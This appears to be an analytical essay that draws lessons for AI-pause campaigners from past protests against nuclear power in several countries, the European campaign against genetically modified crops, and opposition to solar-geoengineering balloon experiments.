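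A state's ability to act depends on its money, staff and information, and on how it is organised. Federalism and independent agencies divide authority, which gives opponents more places to block a policy. Too much centralisation can also reduce the state's ability to act, because a few officials at the top cannot handle all the information they need. People who lose when a policy is made try again when officials carry it out, and a weak state gives them a better chance of winning.

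Kitschelt expected protesters in open systems to work through elections, lobbying, hearings and lawsuits. In closed systems he expected more confrontation, such as site occupations and mass demonstrations. He also expected the state's strength to affect the result. A strong, open state can adopt a new policy and make it work, while a strong, closed one can ignore the protesters. A weak state is likely to be unable to complete its old programme or replace it. This deadlock helps people who want to prevent construction, even if they would have preferred a new energy policy.

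| Country | Kitschelt's classification | Expected strategy and result | What protesters mainly did | Planned reactors given up by 1986 (Kolb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | open, strong | work within the system; large change in policy | party politics, referendum | 7.6% |
| United States | open, weak | work within the system; deadlock | hearings, lawsuits, state ballots, some occupations | 40% |
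| France | closed, strong | confrontation; little change | mass demonstrations, occupations, failed lawsuits | 0% |
| West Germany | closed, weak | both strategies; deadlock | occupations, lawsuits, a new party | 34% |

Kitschelt also adds a third kind of success to the two William Gamson identified, acceptance and new advantages. A movement may change the political system itself, which Kitschelt expected where the system had shut protesters out. The clearest example is the West German Greens, a party that grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement.

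### West Germany and France

In February 1975 a few hundred people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a wine-growing village near the French border. Police removed them, but several thousand people retook the site within days. Opponents had also sued over the building permit. Such a lawsuit normally stopped work, but the licensing authority had ordered construction to proceed at once in the public interest. In March a court in Freiburg cancelled that order because it was not convinced that a delay would cause a power shortage. The occupation lasted most of the year, until the state government and the contractor agreed to a halt. The reactor was never built, although a federal court upheld its permit in 1985.

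In the autumn of 1976, the authorities tried to prevent another occupation, at Brokdorf in northern Germany. The construction company moved its equipment in overnight, and police blocked access to the site before the permit was announced. Two weeks later, ten thousand demonstrators arrived and some of them fought the police. Kolb argues that this battle made nuclear power a leading national issue. Regional branches of the two governing parties, the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats, began to oppose it.

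The politicians' disagreement then affected the courts. In 1977 judges suspended construction at four sites, including Brokdorf, where the court asked how it could determine the public interest when politicians had not agreed on it. The government also began to require workable plans for nuclear waste before licensing a new plant, and it issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. The Brokdorf reactor still opened in 1986, so the protest there did more to stop later reactors than to stop Brokdorf itself.

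French opponents had fewer legal grounds to sue on, because France had no atomic energy law setting out safety principles and they could complain only about procedure. They sued over more than 14 planned power stations between 1975 and 1981, and the courts dismissed or rejected almost every case. An appeals court overturned a rare victory within months.

The largest French protests took place at Creys-Malville, where the state was building Superphénix, a reactor designed to produce more plutonium than it used. Some 20,000 people demonstrated there in July 1976, and between 40,000 and 60,000 came on 31 July 1977. The second demonstration turned into a battle with the police, and a police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a young teacher. Kolb says the French movement lost much of its credibility after that day and never fully recovered. Its mass support declined, and a radical fringe turned to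 more violent tactics.

Violence at Brokdorf did much less harm to the German movement. Kolb says this was because German politicians were already divided and had more to lose. Under proportional representation, even a small Green vote could change the outcome of an election, and the Greens were taking votes from the governing parties. French Greens with similar support posed no such threat, and the main French parties argued mostly about who should own the nuclear industry. After the Socialists won in 1981, they cancelled a planned power station at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance was strong, but built nearly all the others. Kolb attributes the small cut in the programme to expected overcapacity rather than protest, and scores France at zero. The Socialists also let towns hold referendums on nuclear projects, though Kitschelt points out that regional bodies could overrule the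 results.

### The United States and Sweden

American opponents had many legal ways to intervene. They could question witnesses at licensing hearings, sue the regulator and put measures on state ballots. In 1976, California's legislature barred new reactors until the country had a way to dispose of their waste.

American protesters also copied the occupation at Wyhl. On 1 May 1977, police arrested 1,414 people at the site of a planned power station in Seabrook, New Hampshire. Many refused bail, and the state held them in National Guard armouries for up to two weeks. The arrests drew national attention to their group, the Clamshell Alliance, but work on the reactors continued.

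Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts later caused a much longer delay at Seabrook. Federal rules required an evacuation plan for the surrounding area, which included part of his state, and in 1986 he refused to submit one for that part. The owners finished one reactor that year but could not run it commercially until 1990. By then the main owner had gone bankrupt, and the partners had abandoned the second reactor. This is close to what Kitschelt expected of an open but weak state, since the governor of a neighbouring state could delay a finished power station that the federal government wanted to run.

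In Sweden, a large party, the Centre Party, opposed nuclear power. Its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976 after campaigning against it. But his coalition partners wanted more reactors, and the government broke up over the issue in 1978. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Social Democrats agreed to a referendum.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, and all three options on the ballot promised that the country would eventually give it up. Two of them allowed 12 reactors, including those still under construction, to run for their working lives, and together they received 58% of the vote. The third, which would have closed the six operating reactors within ten years, received 38.7%. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor.

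Whether the Swedish movement succeeded depends on the measure. Kitschelt looked at changes in policy, and in 1986 Sweden's promise to close every reactor by 2010 seemed like a large change. Kolb counted reactors, and his figure of 7.6%, or roughly one of 13 planned, makes the Swedish movement one of the least successful he studied. Kolb's measure has held up better, because Sweden had closed only two of its 12 reactors by 2010.

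### A test with 18 countries

Kitschelt's table has only one country in each cell, so if France and Sweden differ in many ways, it cannot show which differences mattered. Kolb therefore added 14 countries and estimated the share of planned reactors that each had given up before the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

Disagreement among politicians was most strongly associated with the share of planned reactors that a country gave up. The correlation was 0.63, on a scale where 1 means that the countries fall in exactly the same order on both measures and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.57 for public hostility to nuclear power and only 0.34 for the strength of protest, a correlation that could easily have arisen by chance. France and West Germany both received the maximum score for protest, while the Netherlands had a fairly weak movement and gave up 60% of its planned reactors.

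Protesters did best where no nuclear industry existed yet. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway were still considering their first reactors when opponents organised, and all four gave up the idea. Their governments had spent little and had no plants to protect. Austria went further and finished a power station at Zwentendorf, but it never opened because 50.47% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum.

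When Kolb left out the four countries without a nuclear industry, the openness of political institutions did matter. But he rated West Germany as open and Sweden as closed, the reverse of Kitschelt's ratings. Much of this disagreement is about labels, because federalism gives challengers more places to intervene, which Kolb counts as openness and Kitschelt counts as a weakness in carrying out policy. Both would expect West Germany's many veto points to help people who wanted to stop a reactor.

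Kolb, who worked at a German foundation for social movements, relied partly on his own ratings of protest and political conflict. He based them on histories by people who knew how each dispute had ended and may therefore have paid more attention to conflict in countries where the nuclear programme failed. The number of reactors a country "planned" is also hard to determine. West Germany matched a 1974 forecast exactly but fell 32% short of one from 1977. Protest may still have mattered despite its weak result, because demonstrations like Brokdorf could help to divide the politicians in the first place.

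### Three accidents

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core but released little radiation. The accident had large political effects where opponents already had allies. Sweden held its referendum within a year. According to Kolb, Spain's Socialists, then in opposition, hardened their position against nuclear power after the accident. When they came to power in 1982, they suspended work on five reactors. The French programme continued almost unchanged.

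The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the worst accident in the industry's history, spread radioactive material across Europe. Dutch opinion had been moving slowly in favour of nuclear power since 1978, and the accident reversed the trend. That August the West German Social Democrats, whose governments had expanded nuclear power, voted to abandon it within ten years. They had been losing votes to the Greens, who had entered the federal parliament in 1983. But the Social Democrats were in opposition and would not lead a government again until 1998, so most of West Germany's reactors stayed open.

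The Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 had a much faster effect in Germany, because Germans had spent the previous ten years arguing about when to close their reactors.

### Germany's exit

Germany's Social Democrats and Greens formed a government in 1998 and negotiated an exit with the power companies. The resulting law of 2002 banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity it could still produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. The companies accepted because they could still earn a return on most of what they had built. Kolb attributes the decision partly to the Greens' place in government, so the movement's largest victory came through a party, more than 20 years after the protest at Wyhl.

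In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years. Opponents returned to the streets and planned a human chain from Stuttgart to the Neckarwestheim power station for 12 March 2011. About 60,000 people took part, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months. Later that month the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022.

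Merkel said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risk, and she may well have been sincere, but French and British leaders kept their reactors after the same disaster. Germany had a movement that could organize large protests immediately and a party that could take votes from the government. It also had a recent law to phase out nuclear power, which Merkel could return to instead of devising a new policy in a few weeks.

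After Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, the German government delayed the nuclear exit again, keeping the last three reactors running for three and a half months past the deadline, until 15 April 2023. It had already agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the 2011 reversal.

### Protest or cost

American utilities would have had good reasons to stop building reactors even if nobody had protested. Before 1973, demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years. Growth then fell to between 2% and 3%, and at 2.5% demand takes 28 years to double. Utilities had therefore ordered more plants than they needed. They cancelled coal-fired plants too, though these attracted much less protest. They placed their last orders for reactors in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered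 after 1973.

Rising interest rates made delays more expensive. If a utility has spent $1 billion on an unfinished reactor and a lawsuit then delays it for four years, the delay adds about $260 million in interest at a 6% rate and more than $570 million at 12%. Protest and high interest rates therefore increased each other's effect, which makes it hard to assign a share of the cost to either.

Kolb cites a 1981 estimate from a German industry magazine that court-ordered delays and changes in safety rules had more than doubled the cost of nuclear electricity. The estimate put the cost at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, when it would have been 6.1 pfennigs without them. But the industry had an interest in blaming courts and regulators, and the estimate does not separate the cost of delays from the cost of safety improvements that engineers might have wanted anyway.

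American estimates don't isolate the cost of protest either. The energy economist Charles Komanoff found that stricter standards in the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the design work. Kolb attributes some of those standards to lawsuits and protest. In *Joule* in 2020, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Some of that came from changing rules and some from poor management.

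France is a useful check on the economic explanation because it also faced high interest rates and slower growth in demand, yet completed nearly all of its programme. Its state-owned utility could borrow with government support and built the same designs many times, and ended up with more capacity than the country needed. A determined government could pay costs that could stop a private American utility.

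Kitschelt considers another economic explanation, that governments protect nuclear power when they have no strong oil companies of their own. This fits France and the United States. But West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, and both retreated from their original plans.

In the United States, most of the cancelled reactors would probably have failed without protest, because nobody needed their electricity. Protest may have determined which projects failed first, and it made those that weren't cancelled more expensive. It probably mattered more in Denmark, where the government dropped its plans after polls showed how unpopular they were, and in West Germany, where the protests at Brokdorf and the lawsuits that followed helped stop new licences for five years.

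### How long the victories lasted

Sweden's parliament voted in 2010, by 174 to 172, to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. It has since removed its limit of ten reactors and approved state support for building more. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all its reactors and repealed it in May 2025.

Economic defeats can also be reversed. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran until 2019, when its owner closed it for losing money. In 2024 the owner agreed to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres. Germany's exit would be harder to undo, because the power companies have begun to dismantle their reactors and have shown little interest in running them again.

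## The campaign against genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have changed directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. Most early GM crops could survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, Bernauer (2003) asked whether GM crops would become as unpopular and uneconomical as nuclear power. They did worse than nuclear power in Europe, where Sweden and West Germany ran reactors for decades but farmers have planted very few GM crops, even though GM crops never caused a disaster like Chernobyl.

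Charlie Harrison studied this campaign in the summer of 2023 to see what AI protesters could learn from it. He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about GM crops and surveyed six historians. He disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests. By his figures, farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops in Europe in 2018 and more than 70 million in the United States. The industry-backed group ISAAA put the European total that year at about 120,000 hectares, nearly all of it in Spain.

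The companies had a lot to lose. According to Harrison, worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, the American company that led the field, was worth more than $25 billion and spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

### Three stages and their dates

Harrison divides the campaign into three stages. In 1996 and 1997 public opinion turned against GM crops. From 1997 to 1999 national governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and supermarkets withdrew GM food. In 1999 the EU stopped approving new GM crops, and it later wrote stricter rules.

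Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Some of this increase may have come after the first bans and supermarket withdrawals, and partly because of them, so the figures can't be assigned to the first stage alone.

Opposition also began earlier than Harrison's first stage suggests. Stephan reviewed the scholarly literature in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* (2012) and found that a sizeable majority of Europeans already thought the technology harmful well before the food scares of the late 1990s, and that 85% of them called for stricter rules. Harrison says that most people had barely heard of GM technology in the mid-1980s. Both could be right, since people can ask for stricter rules in a survey without having thought much about the subject.

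The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and Stephan dates the change in European rules to 1997–2003. Harrison dates the end of the halt in approvals to 2002, which is too early, but otherwise gets the order of events right.

### Mad cow disease and the public mood

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. The cattle had caught it from feed containing the remains of infected animals, so it had nothing to do with genetic modification. But officials had spent years telling the public that beef was safe, and now they were saying the same about GM food. The first shipments of GM crops reached Europe that year, and in February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Harrison treats all three as trigger events and thinks the press amplified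 people's fears by covering GM food more often and with more hostility.

Skogstad's *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* (2011) also argues that a crisis of authority in the EU made opponents of GM crops more credible. Stephan is more doubtful. He points out that Europeans had worried about industrial farming since the 1980s, and prefers to call the scares "catalysts" because they sped up a reaction that had already started. He also suspects that many people distrusted the regulators because they disliked GM food, rather than the other way round.

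The United States had a scandal much more closely connected to GM crops. In 2000, StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. The news started a debate about the rules, but the public soon lost interest. A food scare can evidently damage GM crops even when it has nothing to do with them, but a scare about GM food itself may do little harm if people trust their regulators.

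Many Europeans also objected to GM food for reasons other than danger to their health. Stephan reports that people in European focus groups often did not mention "risk" and talked more about what was morally acceptable. Campaigners used words such as "Frankenfoods" and "genetic pollution", and in France and Italy they linked GM crops to the decline of small farms. English Nature, a British government agency, warned in 1999 that the crops would make farming even more intensive. The European Commission promoted the technology as necessary for Europe to compete. According to *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation*, an Open University working paper, this made GM crops an easy target for people who disliked globalisation.

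### Why supermarkets gave in

Monsanto sold seed to farmers, so shoppers had no Monsanto products to boycott, but they could easily switch supermarkets. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, considers the industry's structure one of the main reasons the campaign worked in Western Europe. Stephan explains that a few large chains dominated European food retailing, which made them vulnerable to a boycott. The farms, seed companies and grain handlers that supplied them were smaller and more numerous, so it was fairly easy to keep GM crops separate from others.

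British shoppers were initially willing to buy GM food. In 1996 the British company Zeneca introduced a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which sold well at first. It stood beside the ordinary purée and cost about 18% less for the same weight, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. Monsanto then refused to label its shipments of GM soybeans, which took away the choice that Zeneca had offered. When the purée ran out, the shops did not reorder it.

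Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients. Its founder, Malcolm Walker, recalls in *Malcolm Walker Retail Week Columns* (2019) that the launch introduced him to Peter Melchett, the director of Greenpeace in Britain, and that the two then worked together on greener fridges. The Independent reported in 1999 that the few people who noticed Iceland's decision had mocked it. According to Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance anti-British* (1999), Iceland's managers said civil servants had told them that they would never find enough non-GM crops and that the policy would harm the national interest.

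Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, pressured the other chains with leaflets and press stories. By May 1999, seven European chains, including Tesco, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer, had said they would stop selling GM food, NZ Herald reported. Sainsbury's had to check more than 12,000 products with over 1,000 suppliers, and did not announce that its own-brand food was free of GM ingredients until July, according to Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys eliminates GM food* (1999).

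Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change. When the lords asked how many, it emerged that only a small percentage had, though even fewer actively wanted GM food. Suppose 3% of a chain's customers would leave to avoid GM ingredients and 0.5% would leave to find them. If the alternative costs little more, the chain gains by removing GM ingredients, even though more than 96% of its customers would stay either way.

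The withdrawals soon affected American farmers. The NZ Herald said US maize exports to the EU had reportedly fallen by 96% in a year, and one large processor was offering to pay more for traditional soybeans. In 2003 the British Retail Consortium, which represented 90% of high-street shops, warned the government that its members would not stock GM food even if Tony Blair persuaded the public to accept it (Townsend, 2003). Even if growing GM crops had been legal, British farmers would have had few places to sell them.

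### Wrecked trials and divided companies

Some campaigners destroyed GM crops in test fields to make trials expensive. Protection for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Harrison cites a study of 50 such actions in Britain, 33 of them carried out secretly, so publicity was often not the aim. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison thinks the raids contributed to the fall, but companies also had less reason to test crops that the EU would not approve and supermarkets would not sell.

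Melchett went to jail briefly in 1999 for wrecking GM maize in Norfolk. In 2000 a jury acquitted him and 27 others of criminal damage, after they argued that they had been protecting nearby crops from GM pollen. English law has a specific defence for people who damage property to protect other property. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI, who failed to persuade a jury, had only blocked an office door, whereas Melchett's group had destroyed the plants they feared.

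Protest also affected decisions inside companies. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, found that the movement weakened managers who favoured biotechnology in German pharmaceutical firms and divided their colleagues. It also made investment look riskier, and some firms moved money away from biotechnology projects in Germany. How much they moved depended on how each firm made decisions.

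### Five governments and 30 votes

EU law gave opponents several chances to block a GM crop. A company applied through one member country to sell the crop, and if other countries objected, all the governments voted. If the governments reached no decision, the Commission could approve the crop by itself. It did this with an insect-resistant maize in January 1997, over the objections of most governments, and Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned the maize.

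In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The five then had 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent a decision in favour. The Commission could still have tried to force approvals through, but it chose not to. Doing so would probably have led to more national bans.

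Green parties were in the French and Italian governments at the time, and Harrison thinks such allies helped the campaign. But Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg had no Green ministers, and Germany, which did, was not one of the five. Public opinion probably mattered more in Greece, where 81% opposed GM food, though Stephan notes that governments' votes did not always follow their voters' opinions.

Harrison argues that differences between national rules then pushed the whole EU towards stricter rules. Companies wanted a single set of rules, and the strictest countries could refuse any set weaker than their own. In the early 2000s the EU made labelling and tracing compulsory, required companies to monitor crops after approval, and limited how much GM material other food could contain.

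The five governments had asked for a pause rather than a ban, and the EU met their condition. Approvals started again in 2004, but by 2012 the EU allowed farmers to grow only two GM crops, a maize and a potato. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the EU on all the main points of a complaint about its restrictions. Several countries kept their bans anyway, and the Commission failed to get them lifted.

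Stephan found little evidence for some economists' view that European companies and farmers wanted protection from American competitors. European biotechnology companies were competing with Monsanto for the same world markets and lost business when the European market closed. Most farmers' organisations had not opposed GM crops at first, and the French government had seen the crops as a way to compete. They changed their minds after consumers turned hostile.

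It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the campaign. Many Europeans disliked GM food before the campaign grew, and Bernauer, quoted by Stephan, describes the campaigners as "piggy-backing" on that feeling. But officials who favoured biotechnology were pressing for weaker rules in the mid-1990s, so public dislike had not been enough to make the rules stricter. The campaigners gave supermarkets and ministers a reason to act on that dislike, and probably had a large influence.

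### Why the same campaign failed in the United States

American groups made similar arguments against GM food, but *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) concludes that they had a negligible impact, while the British movement effectively closed the British market. The paper attributes much of the difference to the food supply chain, including the beliefs of the people who ran the companies in it.

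The American food industry was less concentrated and less exposed to consumer pressure than Europe's, and most of its big companies fought compulsory labels. Without labels, shoppers could not easily avoid GM food. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) mainly argues that European campaigners split the food producers from the biotechnology companies, whereas American farmers, food companies and biotechnology companies stayed united. Public anger, which gave the European groups much of their strength, was also weaker in the United States.

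American opponents also had fewer veto points. Three federal agencies regulated GM crops, often requiring only a notification from the company, and the states had little say. American opponents of nuclear power had many more veto points, because a reactor needs a site and local cooperation, whereas farmers in any state can plant a seed once federal agencies have cleared it. The number of veto points therefore depends on the technology as well as the country.

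Timing may explain part of the difference. American farmers had already been growing GM crops for about five years when concern peaked around 2001 and 2002 and a coalition of groups organised a national campaign. Opponents of nuclear power also did best in countries that had not yet built a nuclear industry. The coalition did get some results. New organic labels in 2002 gave shoppers an indirect way to avoid GM food. Vermont required labels on GM seed, but its governor vetoed a bill that would have made seed companies strictly liable for harm.

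Stephan thinks these explanations leave out culture. Many Europeans see farmland as part of their landscape and food as part of their national identity, while Americans tend to care more about price and convenience. That may help explain why anger spread so easily in Italy. But, as Stephan admits, Spain and Portugal also have strong food traditions and had little public debate about GM crops. Spain grows nearly all the GM maize in Europe.

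### Safety and the cost of the campaign

Scientists were among the first to worry about genetic engineering. In the 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg gave up part of an experiment because he feared that altered bacteria might spread to people, according to Sentience Institute. In 1975 he organised a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors proposed voluntary safety guidelines.

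The campaigners relied heavily on warnings about health, which later research has largely failed to support. A European Commission review in 2010 concluded that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than conventionally bred plants. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations*, say there is now a global scientific consensus that agricultural biotechnology products are safe. The campaigners also raised questions that safety research cannot answer, such as whether a few companies should own so much of the world's seed and how intensively people should farm.

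Critics say the campaign did a lot of damage. ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), from the think tank that gave the Luddite Award, says that European rules caused agricultural biotechnology to collapse on a continent that had helped invent it. Researchers could hardly get permission for field trials, and university laboratories abandoned the subject. The rules were probably only part of the cause. British supermarkets refused to stock GM food, so companies would have had little reason to stay even under lenient rules.

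European consumers probably lost little from the campaign, since food was already cheap and plentiful. Farmers in poor countries may have lost more. The Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on GM organisms, takes a similarly precautionary approach. Ludlow and colleagues call it one of the biggest barriers to biotechnology, especially for countries that struggle to feed their people. Concern about exports also discouraged planting elsewhere, and several American states acted against GM rice to reassure buyers in Asia. The effect of European protest is hard to separate from that of other governments' doubts, so any estimate of harvests lost because of the campaign would be very rough.

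The crops' safety record also limits what AI campaigners can claim from this case. A small movement whose main factual warning is wrong can still defeat a rich industry, so winning does not show that the protesters were right.

### The EU loosens its rules

In June 2026 the EU adopted a law that relaxes its rules for plants made with new genomic techniques. These include CRISPR, a tool for making precise changes to a plant's own genes, often without adding any from another species. The law entered into force on 16 July, but most of it will not apply until July 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Gene-edited Plants Enters Into Force* (2026).

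The law creates two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of genetic changes that could also have come about through ordinary breeding. Once regulators have verified this, they will treat the plants much like any others. NGT-2 covers plants with more than 20 changes, as well as plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide, the two traits that made the first GM crops profitable. NGT-2 plants stay under the GM rules.

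The Brussels Times reported in *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic* that countries can still ban farmers from growing NGT-2 plants that the EU has approved, and that organic farmers may not use NGT-1 or NGT-2 plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no similar route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. The Breakthrough Institute objects in *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* to the exclusion of weedkiller-tolerant crops, because such crops have helped American farmers plough less.

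Friends of the Earth accused politicians of putting the profits of a few large biotechnology companies ahead of farmers' rights. The biologist Detlef Weigel replied to such criticism in Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026). He sees no convincing scientific reason to treat a plant as a traditional GM crop if it contains no foreign DNA and its changes could also have arisen through natural mutation, though some other scientists disagree.

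The campaign's victory over the genetically modified crops of the 1990s has lasted more than 25 years. Campaigners would find it harder to repeat against the new NGT-1 crops. Bags of NGT-1 seed must carry a label, but food made from the plants need not, so shoppers will not see a difference on the shelf. Campaigners could still use the EU's public database of NGT-1 varieties to press supermarkets about their suppliers.

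### What Harrison concluded about AI protest

Harrison thought it was possible but difficult for protest to make the United States unilaterally pause AI development within about five years. He was less sure of this than of his historical account, because he had spent only about ten more hours reading about social movements and there was little research on AI protest.

The GM case is hard to apply to that question because the American campaign failed. Harrison answers that attitudes to regulation can change, and that the United States was more cautious than Europe about many hazards between the 1960s and the mid-1980s. He also chose a campaign that had succeeded, so the case shows that a fairly small movement can block a profitable technology, but not how often this happens.

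He advised AI protesters to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives deciding for everybody. He also suggested an alliance with artists. He opposed sabotaging the chip supply, which he expected to repel the public and bring harsh punishment, but thought protesters might consider disrupting prominent AI events. Campaigners have since tried several of these ideas. Illustrators marched with PauseAI in London, and Pull the Plug has interrupted conferences.

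In 2023 Harrison thought the main obstacle was a lack of political allies, because no party in power supported a pause. The campaigns now have some allies, including the sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill, but those allies do not control Congress. Harrison also wrote that AI had not yet had a trigger event. There have since been two, the breach at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and both are much more closely related to the campaigners' fears than mad cow disease was to GM crops.

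Another of Harrison's conditions, the level of corporate lobbying, has probably got worse. He estimated that AI companies were lobbying no more than biotechnology companies had around 2000, and warned that this could change quickly. AI companies have become far richer since his estimate.

He doubted that a consumer campaign could stop AI development, because the companies were not relying on short-term profit, people used AI for too many things to boycott it, and many models were free. The first reason is weaker now that businesses pay large sums for AI. But a supermarket could replace GM soya with ordinary soya at little cost, whereas a firm that gives up AI has to do without a tool its staff may use every day.

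European governments could keep GM crops out of their own fields regardless of American policy. Harrison points out that software is harder to keep out. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose 400%. He also expected the EU's AI Act to stop member countries from setting stricter rules for frontier models, which would rule out national bans like those of 1997. A single American state could pass strict rules for training, but companies could leave, as Oracle and Tesla did when they moved their headquarters from California to Texas.

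## Two attempts to stop a technology before its use: geoengineering experiments and autonomous weapons

European campaigners fought GM crops that American farmers were already growing. Opponents of solar geoengineering and autonomous weapons began at an earlier stage of development, when they could point to almost no one the technology had hurt. AI pause campaigners are in much the same position.

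Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, probably with a thin haze of particles in the stratosphere. Noticeable cooling would take millions of tonnes of material a year, whereas the two best-known tests would have released a bathtub or two of water and at most about two kilograms of chalk dust.

Opponents feared that governments would treat the prospect of a quick fix as a reason to keep burning coal and oil, and that if a cooling programme stopped suddenly, decades of suppressed warming would arrive within a few years. They also thought each small test would make the next, larger one easier to justify. Few thought the tests themselves would hurt anyone. Supporters replied that a desperate government might one day try to cool the planet anyway, and should know the side effects first. This argument is mostly about what politicians would do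 with the results, so a balloon flight cannot settle it.

### The SPICE balloon

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British university project with £1.6 million from public research councils. Its engineers wanted to find out whether a balloon could hold up a hose that would carry particles into the stratosphere. They planned to begin in October 2011 by pumping water up to a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk.

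In June an independent panel had advised the team to consult the public and interested groups more widely before flying. In late September the research council postponed the test by six months. At about the same time, more than 50 organisations, led by the technology campaigners ETC Group, wrote to the government demanding that it cancel the project. The panel's advice came months before the letter, so the letter was at most part of the reason for the delay.

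In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson of Bristol University, announced that the team had cancelled the balloon flight, and he blamed two other problems. Britain had no rules for such experiments, and people involved in the project had applied for a patent on a similar system before the project began. Watson said most of the team learned of the application only a year into the work, and that it made many of them uncomfortable. Opponents could now say that some of the researchers stood to profit from cooling the planet.

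The campaigners did not cause the patent dispute. But if the research team had kept to its October date, the balloon would probably have flown before the dispute became public, so the objections may have mattered mainly because they added to the delay. The team's laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

The campaign groups also seem to have been more hostile than the general public. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues at Cardiff University discussed the test at length with about 30 people in three British cities. Nearly all were willing to let it go ahead as research, but very few were comfortable with the idea of actually putting particles in the stratosphere.

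### SCoPEx and the Saami Council

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have sent a balloon with propellers about 20 kilometres up. The balloon would have released a small plume of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, then flown back through it to measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have only tested the equipment and released nothing. The researchers chose Sweden after the pandemic made an American launch difficult.

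In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to object to the planned balloon flight. They complained that nobody had consulted them about flying over Saami land and called the technology too dangerous to develop. On 31 March the project's advisory committee recommended that the team hold no flight until it had talked to people in Sweden. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, also withdrew from the project.

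That flight would probably have gone ahead without the letter, since the team already had a launch site, an operator and a planned month. But the committee had not finished its review and might have delayed the flight anyway.

Protest explains less completely the end of the whole project, which Harvard announced three years later, in March 2024. Frank Keutsch, who led it, said he wanted to pursue other research. David Keith, its best-known advocate, had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023. The project had also missed its own launch dates for years before the Saami Council wrote. But scientists who cannot fly their experiment have a good reason to find other work, so the protest may have contributed to the departures.

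### Who carried on

In 2022 the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman launched two balloons from Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. They had no instruments to show whether the gas reached the stratosphere. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Iseman's company, Make Sunsets, moved its launches to the United States and pays for them by selling "cooling credits". A better-funded company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. Harvard's advisory committee had no authority over either company. The Swedish campaign therefore stopped a team that had submitted to outside review, but others went ahead without asking anyone's permission.

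Governments have also paid for outdoor work. Since 2020, Australia has funded trials that spray seawater to brighten the clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, and required the teams to consult local people first. One project would send a little mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container and bring it all back, which gives opponents much less to object to.

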